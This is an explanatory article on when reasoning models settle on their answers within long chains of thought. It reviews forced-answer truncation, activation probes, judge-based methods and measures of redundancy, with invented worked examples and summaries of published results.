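# Early answer commitment and redundant reasoning in long chains of thought

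## What it means for a model to settle on an answer early

Early answer commitment means that a model's final answer stops changing well before the model finishes the written reasoning that seems to lead to it. The models here are reasoning models, which are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before the final answer. This reasoning is called the trace, or chain of thought. A trace and its answer together form a rollout, one complete response to a question.

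On an easy arithmetic problem, a reasoning model may find the result in three lines, check it, solve the problem again by another method, and only then answer. The question of when the model had the result can be understood in at least three ways, and the answer can differ between them.

### How a trace comes about

Language models write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as a chain of decisions, in each of which the model takes in the question and everything it has written so far and picks the next token. The chain ends when the model picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

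*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) represents a reasoning model's output as a trace R between an opening and a closing marker, followed by an answer A. The model chooses the closing marker the same way it chooses any other token. No separate component checks whether the problem is solved to decide when the trace should end.

Training shapes that choice, but the usual reward gives little signal about it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The reward for the paper's first model, R1-Zero, gave equal weight to reaching a correct final answer, which a program could check against the known solution or a set of tests, and to putting the reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek deliberately did not constrain the reasoning itself.

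During training R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each question, and the algorithm scored each response against its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers are right, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and all 16 are formatted correctly. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every right response scores +1 and every wrong one −1. Liu and colleagues explain that the algorithm gives this score to every token in the response. In a right response, the multiplication that solved the problem gets +1, and so does the fourth "let me double-check". Correct traces score the same whether they take 300 tokens or 3,000, and whether or not a reader can follow them.

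So there is no direct pressure on the trace to be short or informative, but there is some indirect pressure. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's responses at 32,768 tokens, and later at 65,536, and a response that reaches the cap before giving an answer has no answer to reward. The algorithm also divides each response's update by its length. Liu and colleagues argue that this favours brevity among correct responses and length among incorrect ones, because a long wrong response gets a smaller penalty per token. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the trace in one language and a safety score that covered the trace as well as the answer. Neither rewards a trace for showing how the model reached its answer.

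*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and offers a proof that no finite expected stopping time is optimal under any reward that ignores length. This can hold only if more text keeps raising the chance of a right answer, even slightly. If extra text sometimes leads a model to abandon a right answer, stopping can be optimal even when there is no penalty for length. This section needs only the weaker claim that such a reward gives the model no reason to skip a further check that might help and carries no penalty.

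### Three events in one trace

In an invented problem, a hall has 17 rows of 24 seats, and 39 seats are broken. The question is how many seats people can use, and the options are 359, 369, 408 and 447. The table shows an eight-step trace and the readings of two instruments after each step, all of them invented.

| Step | Text of the trace | Forced answer | Answer probe's top option |
|---|---|---|---|
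| 0 | (question only) | 447 | 408 (40%) |
| 1 | There are 17 rows of 24 seats, and 39 seats are broken. | 408 | 369 (70%) |
| 2 | 17 times 24 is 408. | 369 | 369 (90%) |
| 3 | 408 minus 39 is 369. | 369 | 369 (95%) |
| 4 | So the answer is 369. | 369 | 369 (97%) |
| 5 | Wait, let me check. 17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 4 is 68, and together that is 408. | 408 | 369 (95%) |
| 6 | So 369 still stands. | 369 | 369 (97%) |
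| 7 | Another way: the broken seats make one full row and 15 more. 16 rows hold 384, and 384 minus 15 is 369. | 369 | 369 (98%) |
| 8 | So the answer is 369. | 369 | 369 (98%) |

The first event is that the answer appears in writing. The number 369 first appears in step 3 as the result of a subtraction, then in step 4 as the proposed answer. Anyone with the text can look for this event, but they need a rule for what counts, because a program that simply took the latest number after step 5 would report 408. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a strict rule, under which an "answer proposal" must contain an answer value and come at a point where the model could plausibly commit and stop within a couple of sentences. A hedge ("maybe it is 369") doesn't count, nor does a sentence that only asks whether 369 is right.

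The second event is that the model would give the answer if its reasoning were stopped. To test this, an experimenter cuts the trace at some point, inserts the closing marker and the opening words of an answer, and lets the model finish, which produces the forced answer. In the example, the model can already give 369 after step 2, before the number appears in the trace, because only one subtraction is left and the model can do it without writing it out.

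At step 5, the forced answer drops back to 408, then recovers. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, discusses this pattern for addition problems. A cut in the middle of a calculation leaves a partial result at the end of the text, and the model may output it even though the network still contains the information for the full answer. Dalton therefore distinguishes an answer that is available when someone asks from one that is stable, meaning it stays correct at every later cut.

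From here on, the settling point means the earliest point in a trace from which the answer, by a stated measure, no longer changes. A model can settle on a wrong answer as firmly as on a right one. *APR* (2026) makes the same argument about redundancy: text can continue redundantly after a wrong answer, so redundancy should be defined by the answer's stability, not by the first appearance of the correct answer. Judged strictly by forced answers, the example settles at step 6. Datta and colleagues would treat a flip as short as the one at step 5 as noise and accept a change of answer only once it has lasted for several steps, which puts the settling point at step 2.

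The third event is that the answer becomes readable from the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes a token. Researchers read it with an answer probe, a small classifier trained on many traces to predict the final answer from the activations. In the example, the probe favours 369 from step 1, before the model has written any arithmetic. The invented problem has four options because the probes in *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) choose among the options of a multiple-choice question.

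A probe reading shows that a trained outside tool can extract the answer at that point. It doesn't by itself show that the model has settled on that answer, a distinction Dalton makes in the heading "Decodability Is Not Commitment". The model might not give that answer if stopped there (at step 1 it gives 408), and it might not be using the information at all.

Boppana and colleagues compare all three readings, using a second language model to read the text. They use the differences between the readings to define performative reasoning as text that reads as deliberation although the model's internal state already strongly favours one answer. The definition doesn't require any intent to mislead, though the word "performative" may suggest it. "Wait, let me check" in step 5 fits the definition according to the probe, which stays at 95%, but not clearly according to the forced answer, which changed.

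The three events need not come in this order. A poorly trained probe can miss an answer that the model would readily give, and a model can write down a guess in its second line and abandon it in its tenth. An outsider can find a written answer by reading the text, but forcing an answer requires the raw trace and the ability to edit it, and probing requires access to the network's internals. The companies behind the leading closed models do not show raw traces, so most of the measurements come from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network.

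### Three senses of "redundant"

The word "redundant," used for the reasoning after a model settles on an answer, is also ambiguous. Researchers call part of a trace redundant for three different reasons, and they do not always say which.

Some papers call reasoning redundant when it repeats earlier text. *CoTJudger* (2026) marks a step as redundant if it restates or expands one earlier step without adding key meaning, and advises that a step with a new intermediate result is probably not redundant. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers any step that does not advance the solution beyond the previous step, including hesitation and self-checking without new insight.

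Settling on an answer early sometimes means that the later reasoning does not change the answer. Zhai and colleagues call a step redundant if the model, made to stop before it, would still reach the right answer. They distinguish this from whether the model produced the step in vain. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) call steps "epiphenomenal" if they leave the final answer's probability unchanged. The boundary in the title is the single step at which the model's confidence rises most.

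Sometimes the text also tells a reader nothing new, though this depends on who is reading. Zhai and colleagues also gave their cut traces to an outside model to see how much of a trace it could do without. This test covers a reader who wants only the answer. Someone who wants to know which method the model used, or whether anything improper influenced it, needs other parts of the text.

A step can be redundant in one of the three senses but not the other two, and the invented trace has an example for each sense. Step 6 repeats step 4 almost word for word, but it changes the forced answer from 408 back to 369, and a reader learns from it that the check succeeded. Step 7 doesn't change the forced answer, but it repeats no earlier text and gives a reader a second, independent route to 369. Step 2 adds nothing for a reader with a calculator, but its text is new and it changes the forced answer.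 Step 8 is redundant in all three senses.

Some definitions mix the senses. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (Zhen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) separates "internal" redundancy, which is repetition and stalling before the first correct answer, from "external" redundancy, which is everything after it. Internal redundancy is judged by content and external redundancy only by position, so step 7 counts as external redundancy no matter how much it adds.

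Here, "redundant share" always has the second sense, the fraction of a trace's tokens that come after the settling point. Its value depends on which event marks that point. Counted in steps instead of tokens for simplicity, the redundant share of the invented eight-step trace is seven-eighths by the probe, three-quarters by forced answers with the brief flip ignored, a half by the first written proposal, and a quarter by strict forced answers.

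This is commonly called "overthinking", a term that became attached to reasoning models after Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, printed a response that solved 2 plus 3 thirteen times. Later papers define it differently. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines it as extra tokens that don't improve performance. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) includes reasoning that is too long or too complex, and lists lost accuracy as a possible effect. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) divides reasoning that continues past a right answer into verbose overthinking, which keeps that answer, and harmful overthinking, which ends on a wrong one.

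The word implies that the checking was wasteful, which one trace is rarely enough to show. The check in step 5 found no error, but the same habit might find one on a harder problem, and the model can't predict which problems need it. Judging whether checking is wasteful requires comparing, across many traces, the errors it catches with the tokens it uses and the answers it loses.

### What depends on it

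Early commitment matters partly because long traces take money and time. Every token takes another pass through the network, so a trace ten times as long takes about ten times as many passes. Zhai and colleagues list the effects as higher latency and greater use of GPU time and energy. The user has to wait through the whole trace for the answer. Developers can reduce these effects in two main ways. Early exit stops the trace before the model ends it and takes the answer available at that point. A length penalty is a term in the training reward that gives longer responses a lower reward.

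Early commitment also matters for oversight. A monitor is a person or model that reads a trace to detect something about the behaviour behind it, such as a flawed argument or an intention to cheat. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can do this. The hope that monitoring will work rests largely on faithfulness, which is how well a trace reflects what actually produced the answer. If the model settled on its answer at step 2, the later steps cannot be a record of how it first reached that answer, even if they read like one.

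These two interests conflict. A developer who pays by the token would want to drop steps 5 to 8 of the invented trace, since the answer is 369 with or without them, but an overseer would then lose the only sign that the model checked its work. That sign is useful only if the check could have changed the answer, which can't be determined from the text alone.

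## Finding where the answer is first written

The simplest way to estimate when a model had its answer uses only the text of the trace. Researchers split the trace into steps, or into rounds that each arrive at an answer. A second language model, acting as a judge, marks the earliest one that states an answer to the question, and the researchers count the tokens after it.

Chen and colleagues did this in a paper first posted in December 2024 and later revised. The revised version covers two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview (an early model from Alibaba's Qwen team). They tested the models on three sets of maths problems: ASDIV (elementary-school word problems), GSM8K (slightly harder word problems) and MATH500 (high-school competition problems). They defined a "solution" as a part of the response that explicitly contains an answer, and used Llama-3.3-70B to split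 each response into solutions. Most responses contained two to four.

Among responses that contained the correct answer, the first solution already contained it in more than 92% of cases. That solution usually took up less than 60% of the response's tokens. On ASDIV, QwQ-32B-Preview's first solution averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7% of the response.

### The efficiency ratio

Chen and colleagues turned this observation into a score, which they call outcome efficiency:

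$$\text{outcome efficiency} = \frac{s_1 f_1 + s_2 f_2 + \dots + s_N f_N}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of problems, and $f_i$ is the fraction of response $i$'s tokens that the model had written when it first reached the correct answer. The factor $s_i$ is 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the response and 0 otherwise. In the response that solved 2 plus 3 thirteen times, the first solution took 39 of 901 tokens, so $f_i$ is 39/901, or 4.3%.

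The table shows four invented responses to problems whose correct answer is 42. Each response is 1,000 tokens long.

| Response | Answers written, and where | Final answer | Contribution to the score | Tokens after the first answer that matches the final one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 at token 300, 42 at 700 | 42 | 0.30 | 70% |
| B | 40 at token 400, 42 at 800 | 42 | 0.80 | 20% |
| C | 40 at token 200, 40 at 600 | 40 | 0 | 80% |
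| D | 42 at token 200, 45 at 700 | 45 | 0.20 | 30% |

Outcome efficiency is (0.30 + 0.80 + 0 + 0.20) / 4, or 32.5%. This does not mean the other 67.5% of the text is redundant, because response C is wrong and would contribute zero even if it had stopped at token 200. The last column, which compares each response with its own final answer, averages 50%.

The efficiency score depends on both accuracy and length, so a model that writes only one solution gets an efficiency equal to its accuracy. On MATH500, Llama-3.3-70B therefore has an efficiency of 75.4%, the same as its accuracy, while DeepSeek-R1 has an efficiency of 51.0% even though it solves 96.4% of the problems.

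Dividing the score by accuracy roughly removes the mixture, leaving an estimate of how far through the response the right answer first appears, among responses that contain it. The estimate is slightly too high if the model sometimes finds the right answer and then drops it. The last column below shows this estimate for the results Chen and colleagues report for QwQ-32B-Preview. Their paper includes two harder tests, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the 2024 AIME (a competition for strong high-school students).

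| Test | Accuracy | Average tokens | Outcome efficiency | Efficiency divided by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 96.9% | 742 | 41.9% | 43% |
| GSM8K | 94.8% | 773 | 50.7% | 53% |
| MATH500 | 93.0% | 2,408 | 52.3% | 56% |
| GPQA | 59.6% | 3,228 | 51.4% | 86% |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 9,481 | 38.4% | 82% |

On the school-level problems, the right answer first appears around the middle of the response, while on the harder tests it appears more than four-fifths of the way through. The idea that a model solves the problem and then keeps reasoning unnecessarily therefore fits easy problems much better than hard ones. The AIME figure is rough because the test has few problems.

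QwQ-32B-Preview also re-solves easy problems more often, writing an average of 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.0 on the two hardest. Some extra solutions use a new method. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o group the thirteen solutions to 2 plus 3 by strategy, and it found seven groups, including counting objects, subtracting to check, and converting to Roman numerals. The first solutions from each group together make up 35.8% of the tokens, compared with the 4.3% needed to first reach the answer.

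### The first correct answer or the first matching answer

A judge can search for either the correct answer or the model's final answer. The choice matters only when the response ends on a wrong answer. In response C, the correct answer never appears, so a search for it finds nothing. In response D, the correct answer appears at token 200, so a search for it counts everything afterward as waste, including the text where the model switched to a wrong answer. A search for the model's final answer finds 45 at token 700, where the response settled.

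In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) split traces into steps at blank lines and have a judge model find the earliest step in which the correct answer appears. They divide that step's number by the total number of steps to get the early-correctness ratio. The median ratio was 0.327 for QwQ-32B, the full release that followed the preview model, and 0.427 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The ratio varied widely from one problem to the next, and Tu and colleagues conclude that no single fixed stopping point would suit all of them. The ratio counts steps, which vary in length, so it can't be compared directly with a share of tokens.

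Looking for the correct answer restricts the sample to responses that contain it, which can hide how often later rounds fix mistakes. Suppose one model gets 92 of 100 problems right at the first attempt and later fixes all 8 mistakes, while another gets 46 right at the first attempt and fixes only 4 of its 54 mistakes. Among responses that contain the correct answer, the first attempt was right in 92 of 100 for one model and 46 of 50 for the other, which is 92% for both. The 92% reported by Chen and colleagues could come from either kind of model.

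Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, avoid the problem by keeping every response, right or wrong. They collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. A judge model listed the candidate answers in each trace and their positions, and a program checked them against the known solution. Between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, came after the first candidate. Those tokens raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

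That gain is the mistakes repaired minus the right answers lost. Kang and colleagues also compared each pair of neighbouring candidate answers. The answer stayed the same in over 90% of pairs, and usually went from wrong to right in under 2%. A trace with five candidates has four pairs, so the share of traces that contain a repair can be higher than the share of pairs that are repairs.

*APR* looks for the model's own final answer in the trace so that training can penalize the text after it. It also tests how often the first answer is the same as the last, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge, extracted the sentence in which each MATH500 trace first reached a complete answer. This answer matched the final one in 95.78% of cases, with little difference between easy and hard levels. The judge's instructions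 for this test left out the final answer. A judge told to find that answer would find a match even if the model had first reached a different one.

The result comes from one small model on problems of moderate difficulty. The broader data from Kang and colleagues point the same way.

*APR*'s definition doesn't depend on correctness, so it can also be used to compare right and wrong responses. On six maths benchmarks with 16 responses per problem, the share of the trace after the final answer first appeared averaged 39.8% for right responses and 42.5% for wrong ones. Sampling only correct responses therefore slightly understates the redundant share for this model, although one might expect it to exaggerate that share because the sample contains more easy problems.

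Some responses have no final answer to match. For traces from the same model that hit a limit of 8,192 tokens before finishing, *APR* searched for the known correct answer instead. Averaged over four benchmarks, 23.2% of these traces contained the correct answer. In those cases, about 61% of the trace came after the answer first appeared.

### What the judge gets wrong

Models sometimes propose an answer and later abandon it. *APR* describes its marker as the point where the answer becomes stable, but the marker is the sentence where the final answer first appears. If a trace proposes 369, switches to 371 and returns to 369, the marker falls on the first 369. A stricter rule picks the earliest candidate answer that matches the final answer and is followed only by matching candidates. This gives a settling point in the sense used here, measured on written answers. It requires a judge that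 lists all the candidates, like the one Kang and colleagues use.

The answer a model drops may have been correct. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's wrong traces were much longer on average than its correct ones, and offers two possible explanations. The model may follow a wrong approach until it gives up, or it may find the correct solution, wrongly reject it during a check, and give a different answer. In the second case, the formula from Chen and colleagues sets $s_i$ to 1 even though the final answer is wrong.

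A judge that looks for written answers can also miss a good start, because an unfinished approach may not contain an answer. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) examined the separate approaches within wrong responses and tested whether each could have led to the correct answer. A notable share of the early ones could have, but the model had left them unfinished. In one example, the model set two expressions equal, a valid way to find where two curves meet, then moved to other ideas and used about 7,270 more tokens without reaching the correct answer.

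Guesses cause the opposite error. If a model writes "maybe it is 369" in its second line and then spends a page deriving 369, a judge looking for 369 may mark the second line and count the whole derivation as redundant. *APR*'s rule-based method can make this error. It picks the earliest sentence that contains the final answer and either includes a concluding word or comes just before a checking phrase such as "wait" or "verify". Its concluding words include "therefore" and "thus", but also "maybe", "perhaps" and "seem". The stricter test for an answer proposal described earlier excludes hedges, so it would reject those sentences but place the marker later.

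In the problem about the hall with 39 broken seats, *APR*'s rules would skip step 3 ("408 minus 39 is 369") because it has no concluding word and no checking phrase follows it. They would mark step 4 ("So the answer is 369"). A judge told to find the first sentence that reaches the answer would probably mark step 3. When no sentence meets both conditions, the rules put the marker at the end of the trace and record no redundancy, which lowers the average.

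*APR* also reports an alternative, a copy of the model Qwen3-8B trained on 12,000 examples labelled by Gemini 3 Flash. On 500 manually verified traces, it picked exactly the right sentence 66.4% of the time. About four-fifths of its misses were only slightly off, so the marker was clearly in the wrong place in roughly 7% of traces. That error rate is tolerable when averaging over thousands of traces, but much less so when judging a single one. On the AIME problems, whose traces are longer, the trained model tended to place the answer later than the rules did.

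Kang and colleagues had people check 426 candidates that their judge had extracted from 100 rollouts, and the checkers accepted 94% of them as real. This check didn't measure how many candidates the judge missed, and missing an early one makes the answer seem to arrive later than it did. The distribution of first positions stayed much the same with a different judge model or different instructions, which is reassuring, but different judges can miss the same candidates.

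The wording of a conclusion is a poor guide to whether the model has finished. Tu and colleagues trained a small neural network on their models' activations to recognise the steps after the first correct answer, and it reached 92% to 95% accuracy. However, it often marked those steps as starting right after phrases such as "Final answer" or "In conclusion", including in cases where the conclusion was wrong and the model would have gone on to correct it. The same phrases could mislead a judge that reads only the text.

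All of these methods need an answer short enough to recognise. The measurements from Chen and colleagues, Kang and colleagues and *APR* come from problems with a checkable result, mostly in maths, where a judge is most likely to succeed. A proof or an essay has no single sentence that contains the answer, and a program may appear in several drafts that differ by one line. Running each draft against the tests would find the first one that works, but would miss any earlier reasoning that had already settled the design.

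*The First Impression Problem* (2025) splits a trace at blank lines or at words such as "Wait" and "But", and looks for the earliest chunk that contains the final answer. This can fail on multiple-choice questions, because the model may describe its chosen option without writing the letter. The workaround is to treat summary and reflection words as a sign that the model has chosen an answer, but this brings back the problem with conclusion phrases. Forcing the model to answer avoids this, because it has to name an option.

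## Cutting the trace and forcing an answer

Searching a trace for written answers misses any answer that the model could already give but has not yet written. Forcing an answer can reveal it. In the problem about the hall with 39 broken seats, for example, the model could give 369 one step before writing it.

### The procedure

1. Let the model finish, and keep its trace and its final answer as the reference.
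2. Choose the cut points. These can fall after every sentence, at fixed fractions of the trace, or after fixed numbers of tokens.
3. At each cut, discard the rest of the trace and add the marker that closes it, usually with a few words that lead into an answer.
4. Record the forced answer. With open-ended questions the experimenter can sample several answers at each cut and count them. With multiple choice, one pass through the network gives the probability of every option.
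5. Plot two curves against the position of the cut. The agreement curve gives the share of forced answers that match the model's own final answer, and the accuracy curve gives the share that match the correct one.

The agreement curve ends near 100% because the last cut keeps the whole trace, while the accuracy curve ends near the model's ordinary accuracy. If agreement is high but accuracy is low at early cuts, the model is committing to wrong answers early.

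The choice of cut points can distort both curves. Cutting at fractions of a trace is only possible once the trace is finished. Cutting at fixed token counts creates a selection problem, because traces on easy questions end before the later cuts. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) measured this in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* using Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They tested it on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with up to ten options.

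| Tokens of reasoning allowed | Traces still running | Accuracy of forced answers from those traces | Accuracy over all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| 512 | 80.6% | 52.4% | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 31.0% | 50.3% | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 5.8% | 51.7% | 76.6% |

In the last column, traces that have already ended keep their own answers, and accuracy climbs almost to the 76.8% that the model scores with no limit. The column for unfinished traces is flat because the easier questions have left the sample, so the flat column is not evidence that thousands of tokens of reasoning add nothing.

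### The test before reasoning models

Researchers were truncating chains of thought before reasoning models existed. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, called the method "early answering" and used it to look for post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after its conclusion is already fixed. They ran a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tests and sampled 100 chains of thought per question, averaging only four sentences each. They cut each chain before the first sentence and after every sentence, then asked for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability of each option.

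To turn the agreement curve into one number, they took the area between the curve and the 100% line. The area is 0 if the model gives the same answer at every cut, and it grows as the answer depends on more of the text. These are four of the eight tests:

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
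| LogiQA (logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three tests with the smallest areas, which all cover school-level science, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA.

The high agreement on ARC Easy mostly follows from the model's accuracy. If the model is right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, the two answers must agree at least 92% of the time. Agreement this high means the model did not need the reasoning for these questions, so the result is little evidence of how the model uses reasoning when it does need it.

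The result on LogiQA is more surprising. Reasoning often changed the model's answers but raised its accuracy by only one point, so it must have made right answers wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones. Someone who looked only at the accuracy curve would have concluded that the reasoning had no effect.

Lanham and colleagues cautioned that the test has limits, because reasoning that affects the answer can still misdescribe how the model reached it, and post-hoc reasoning can still be accurate. A follow-up, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), reused the test and found that agreement with the final answer was already high early in an ordinary chain of thought.

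### Where reasoning models settle

The same experiment gives a much more detailed picture of reasoning models' traces, which run to thousands of tokens and can be cut in many more places than a four-sentence chain of thought.

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, cut traces after every sentence, closed them, and had the model answer by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They divided the position of each trace's settling point by the number of sentences in the trace, so a ten-sentence trace that settles at the seventh sentence scores 0.7.

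The paper's abstract puts convergence on mathematics at 60% of the reasoning steps, the figure that tends to get repeated. The distributions in the body of the paper look later, with scores clustering around 0.8 for GSM8K and MATH-500 and near 0.9 for GPQA and the 2024 AIME. Both can be true, since a long tail of early convergence would pull the average below 0.8. On the harder tests, though, models most often settle on an answer in about the last tenth of the trace.

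On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the scores cluster near 0. The model usually gives its final answer before writing any reasoning. Its accuracy was only 35%, so most of those immediate answers were wrong, and the reasoning rarely corrected them.

In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) took MATH500 traces from a 7-billion-parameter model of the same type, averaging about 2,391 tokens. They kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of each trace and added a cue like "Wait, I have enough information to get the final answer". Of the problems the model had solved with its full trace, it still correctly answered over 90% with 75% of the trace, about three-quarters with 50%, and nearly half with 25%.

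When the trace is cut halfway, the model loses about one in four of its right answers. That is a large loss for a model that solves most of the test, so Han and colleagues' conclusion that later steps contribute little to correctness seems too strong for the middle of the trace. The last quarter is more likely to be redundant, although even there the loss can reach 10%.

They also report that cutting turned some wrong answers into right ones, and did so more often the shorter the cut. They take this as a sign that extra reasoning misleads the model. Some of it surely does, but a model that solves a problem on three attempts out of ten will sometimes get it right when a failed attempt is removed and it has to answer again, even if the discarded text did no harm. The net effect also depends on how many problems the model solved before the cut. If it solved 90 of 100, and the cut preserves 90%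 of those right answers and corrects 20% of the 10 wrong ones, it ends with 83.

### Counting the switches

Datta and colleagues forced an answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence, which makes it possible to count how often the answer changes. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and several sizes of Qwen3 on four kinds of task: multiple-choice questions cut down to four options, mathematics with short numeric answers, writing a query for a search tool, and choosing one tool from a list. The table shows results for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B.

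| Task | Answer never changes | Average switches | Average switches after smoothing | Share of tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 | 35.7% |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 7.15 | 1.64 | 42.6% |
| Search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 | 64.7% |
| Tool choice | 97.7% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 41.3% |

Smoothing, which ignores answers that don't last, removes most of the switches.

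The answer changes in only 32% of queries on average, but the rate is about 80% for numeric answers and about 2% for tool choice. The average is therefore not useful to a reader interested in mathematics.

The other headline figure, an average of 760 tokens after the last switch, also depends on whether the counts are smoothed. It is close to the plain average of the four smoothed counts, about 756 tokens. The unsmoothed counts average about 549.

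The shares in the last column appear to cover only traces with at least one switch. By Datta and colleagues' definition, every token in a trace whose answer never changes comes after the settling point. Such traces make up 97.7% of the tool-choice task, so the average there could hardly be as low as 41.3% if it included them. Counting traces without a switch as fully redundant would raise the multiple-choice share from 36% to roughly 73%, and the numeric share from 43% to roughly 54%.

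In the traces that do switch answers, the last switch comes about 64% of the way through on multiple-choice questions and 57% on questions with numeric answers.

The model switched answers more often on harder tests. On the 2026 AIME, it averaged 14.3 switches per trace, and 16.4% of the tokens came after the last one. Smoothing doubled that share to 32.9%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, accuracy was 5.2% and the answer never changed on 39.2% of questions. So on at least a third of the questions, the model had a wrong answer before its first sentence and never changed it.

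### Choices that move the result

These studies differ in how they elicit the answer. Liu and Wang add only the closing marker. Datta and colleagues also write the start of the answer format, such as an opening box for a number, so that the next token has to be the answer. A bare marker is less intrusive, but it may let the model keep calculating afterwards, which would make the answer look available earlier than it was. Han and colleagues' cue is the most intrusive, since it inserts a claim that the reasoning is sufficient into the model's own text.

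Carlon and colleagues tried three closings on Qwen3-14B: a bare marker, a phrase about the reasoning so far, and a sentence about the user's limited time. Comparisons between conditions came out much the same with each closing, but absolute accuracy was a little less stable. When they mentioned a token limit only at the moment of answering, accuracy on GPQA at 512 tokens fell by 2.9 points, with an error interval that just reached zero. That drop is small next to the differences between tasks, but it could matter when comparing two models a few points apart.

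The number of answers per cut matters most when the model is unsure. Suppose a model gives option A with 80% probability at every cut, so that nothing changes at all. With one sampled answer per cut, the last five cuts will include some other option about two-thirds of the time, and a strict search will then find a late "switch" that is only sampling noise. Taking several samples helps slowly. With $n$ samples and a true probability $p$, the standard error is

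$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which at $p = 0.5$ is 16 points for 10 samples and 5 points for 100.

Greedy decoding avoids sampling noise, but it treats an option with 51% probability the same as one with 99%. Reading the option probabilities, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023, avoids both problems but works only if the answer is a single token or a choice from a short list. Datta and colleagues restricted their mathematics problems to those with single-token answers for this reason. For search queries, they had to sample whole queries and counted two as the same if their similarity score was at least 0.9, so some of the switches there may be noise.

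In Carlon and colleagues, three repeat runs of one comparison on the 198 hardest GPQA questions gave differences of −1.5, 0 and +3.5 points, so a single trace per question can't support a claim about effects of that size.

Researchers must also choose whether to record the first cut where the forced answer matches the final one or the cut from which it matches at every later cut. In the hall example, the first match comes at step 2 and the lasting match at step 6. A first match can easily happen by luck. A model that guessed at random among four options, independently at each of ten cuts, would match its final answer at least once 94% of the time. A lasting match is much less likely to happen by luck, but a single stray change of answer near the end can push it later, and more closely spaced cuts give more chances for such a change. Settling points from studies with different spacing are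 therefore not comparable unless both studies smoothed their answers.

The answer can also change after several consecutive cuts have agreed. When Liu and Wang stopped the trace as soon as several consecutive cuts gave the same answer, their 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 91% to 55%. Rules for stopping a trace while the model is still generating it have to deal with this, because there are no later answers yet to show whether the agreement lasts.

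Multiple choice adds chance agreement. With four equally likely options, a pure guess matches the final answer a quarter of the time. If $a$ is the observed agreement and $c$ the agreement expected from guessing, the usual correction is

$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Agreement of 55% then becomes 40% with four options and 50% with ten. This assumes that guesses spread evenly over the options, but a model may favour certain letters, which would make its guesses agree with each other more often than $c$.

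A control with real text is safer. Carlon and colleagues replaced the model's unfinished reasoning with other text of the same length, then forced an answer. Pooled over both tests and several lengths, Qwen3-14B got 52% right after its own reasoning, 43% after the same tokens in shuffled order, 39% after random tokens, and 34% after reasoning from a different question. So the forced answers draw on the content of the trace, though the model reaches much of its accuracy without it. Reasoning from a different question led to lower accuracy than random tokens, perhaps because it reads as coherent evidence for some other answer.

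### A guess or a decision

However these choices are made, the method itself is open to an objection. Without the cut, the model would have kept reasoning, so the forced answer may measure what it can guess from its reasoning so far rather than what it has decided. Carlon and colleagues accept this, and describe their own measurements as showing which answer is available, not when the model decided.

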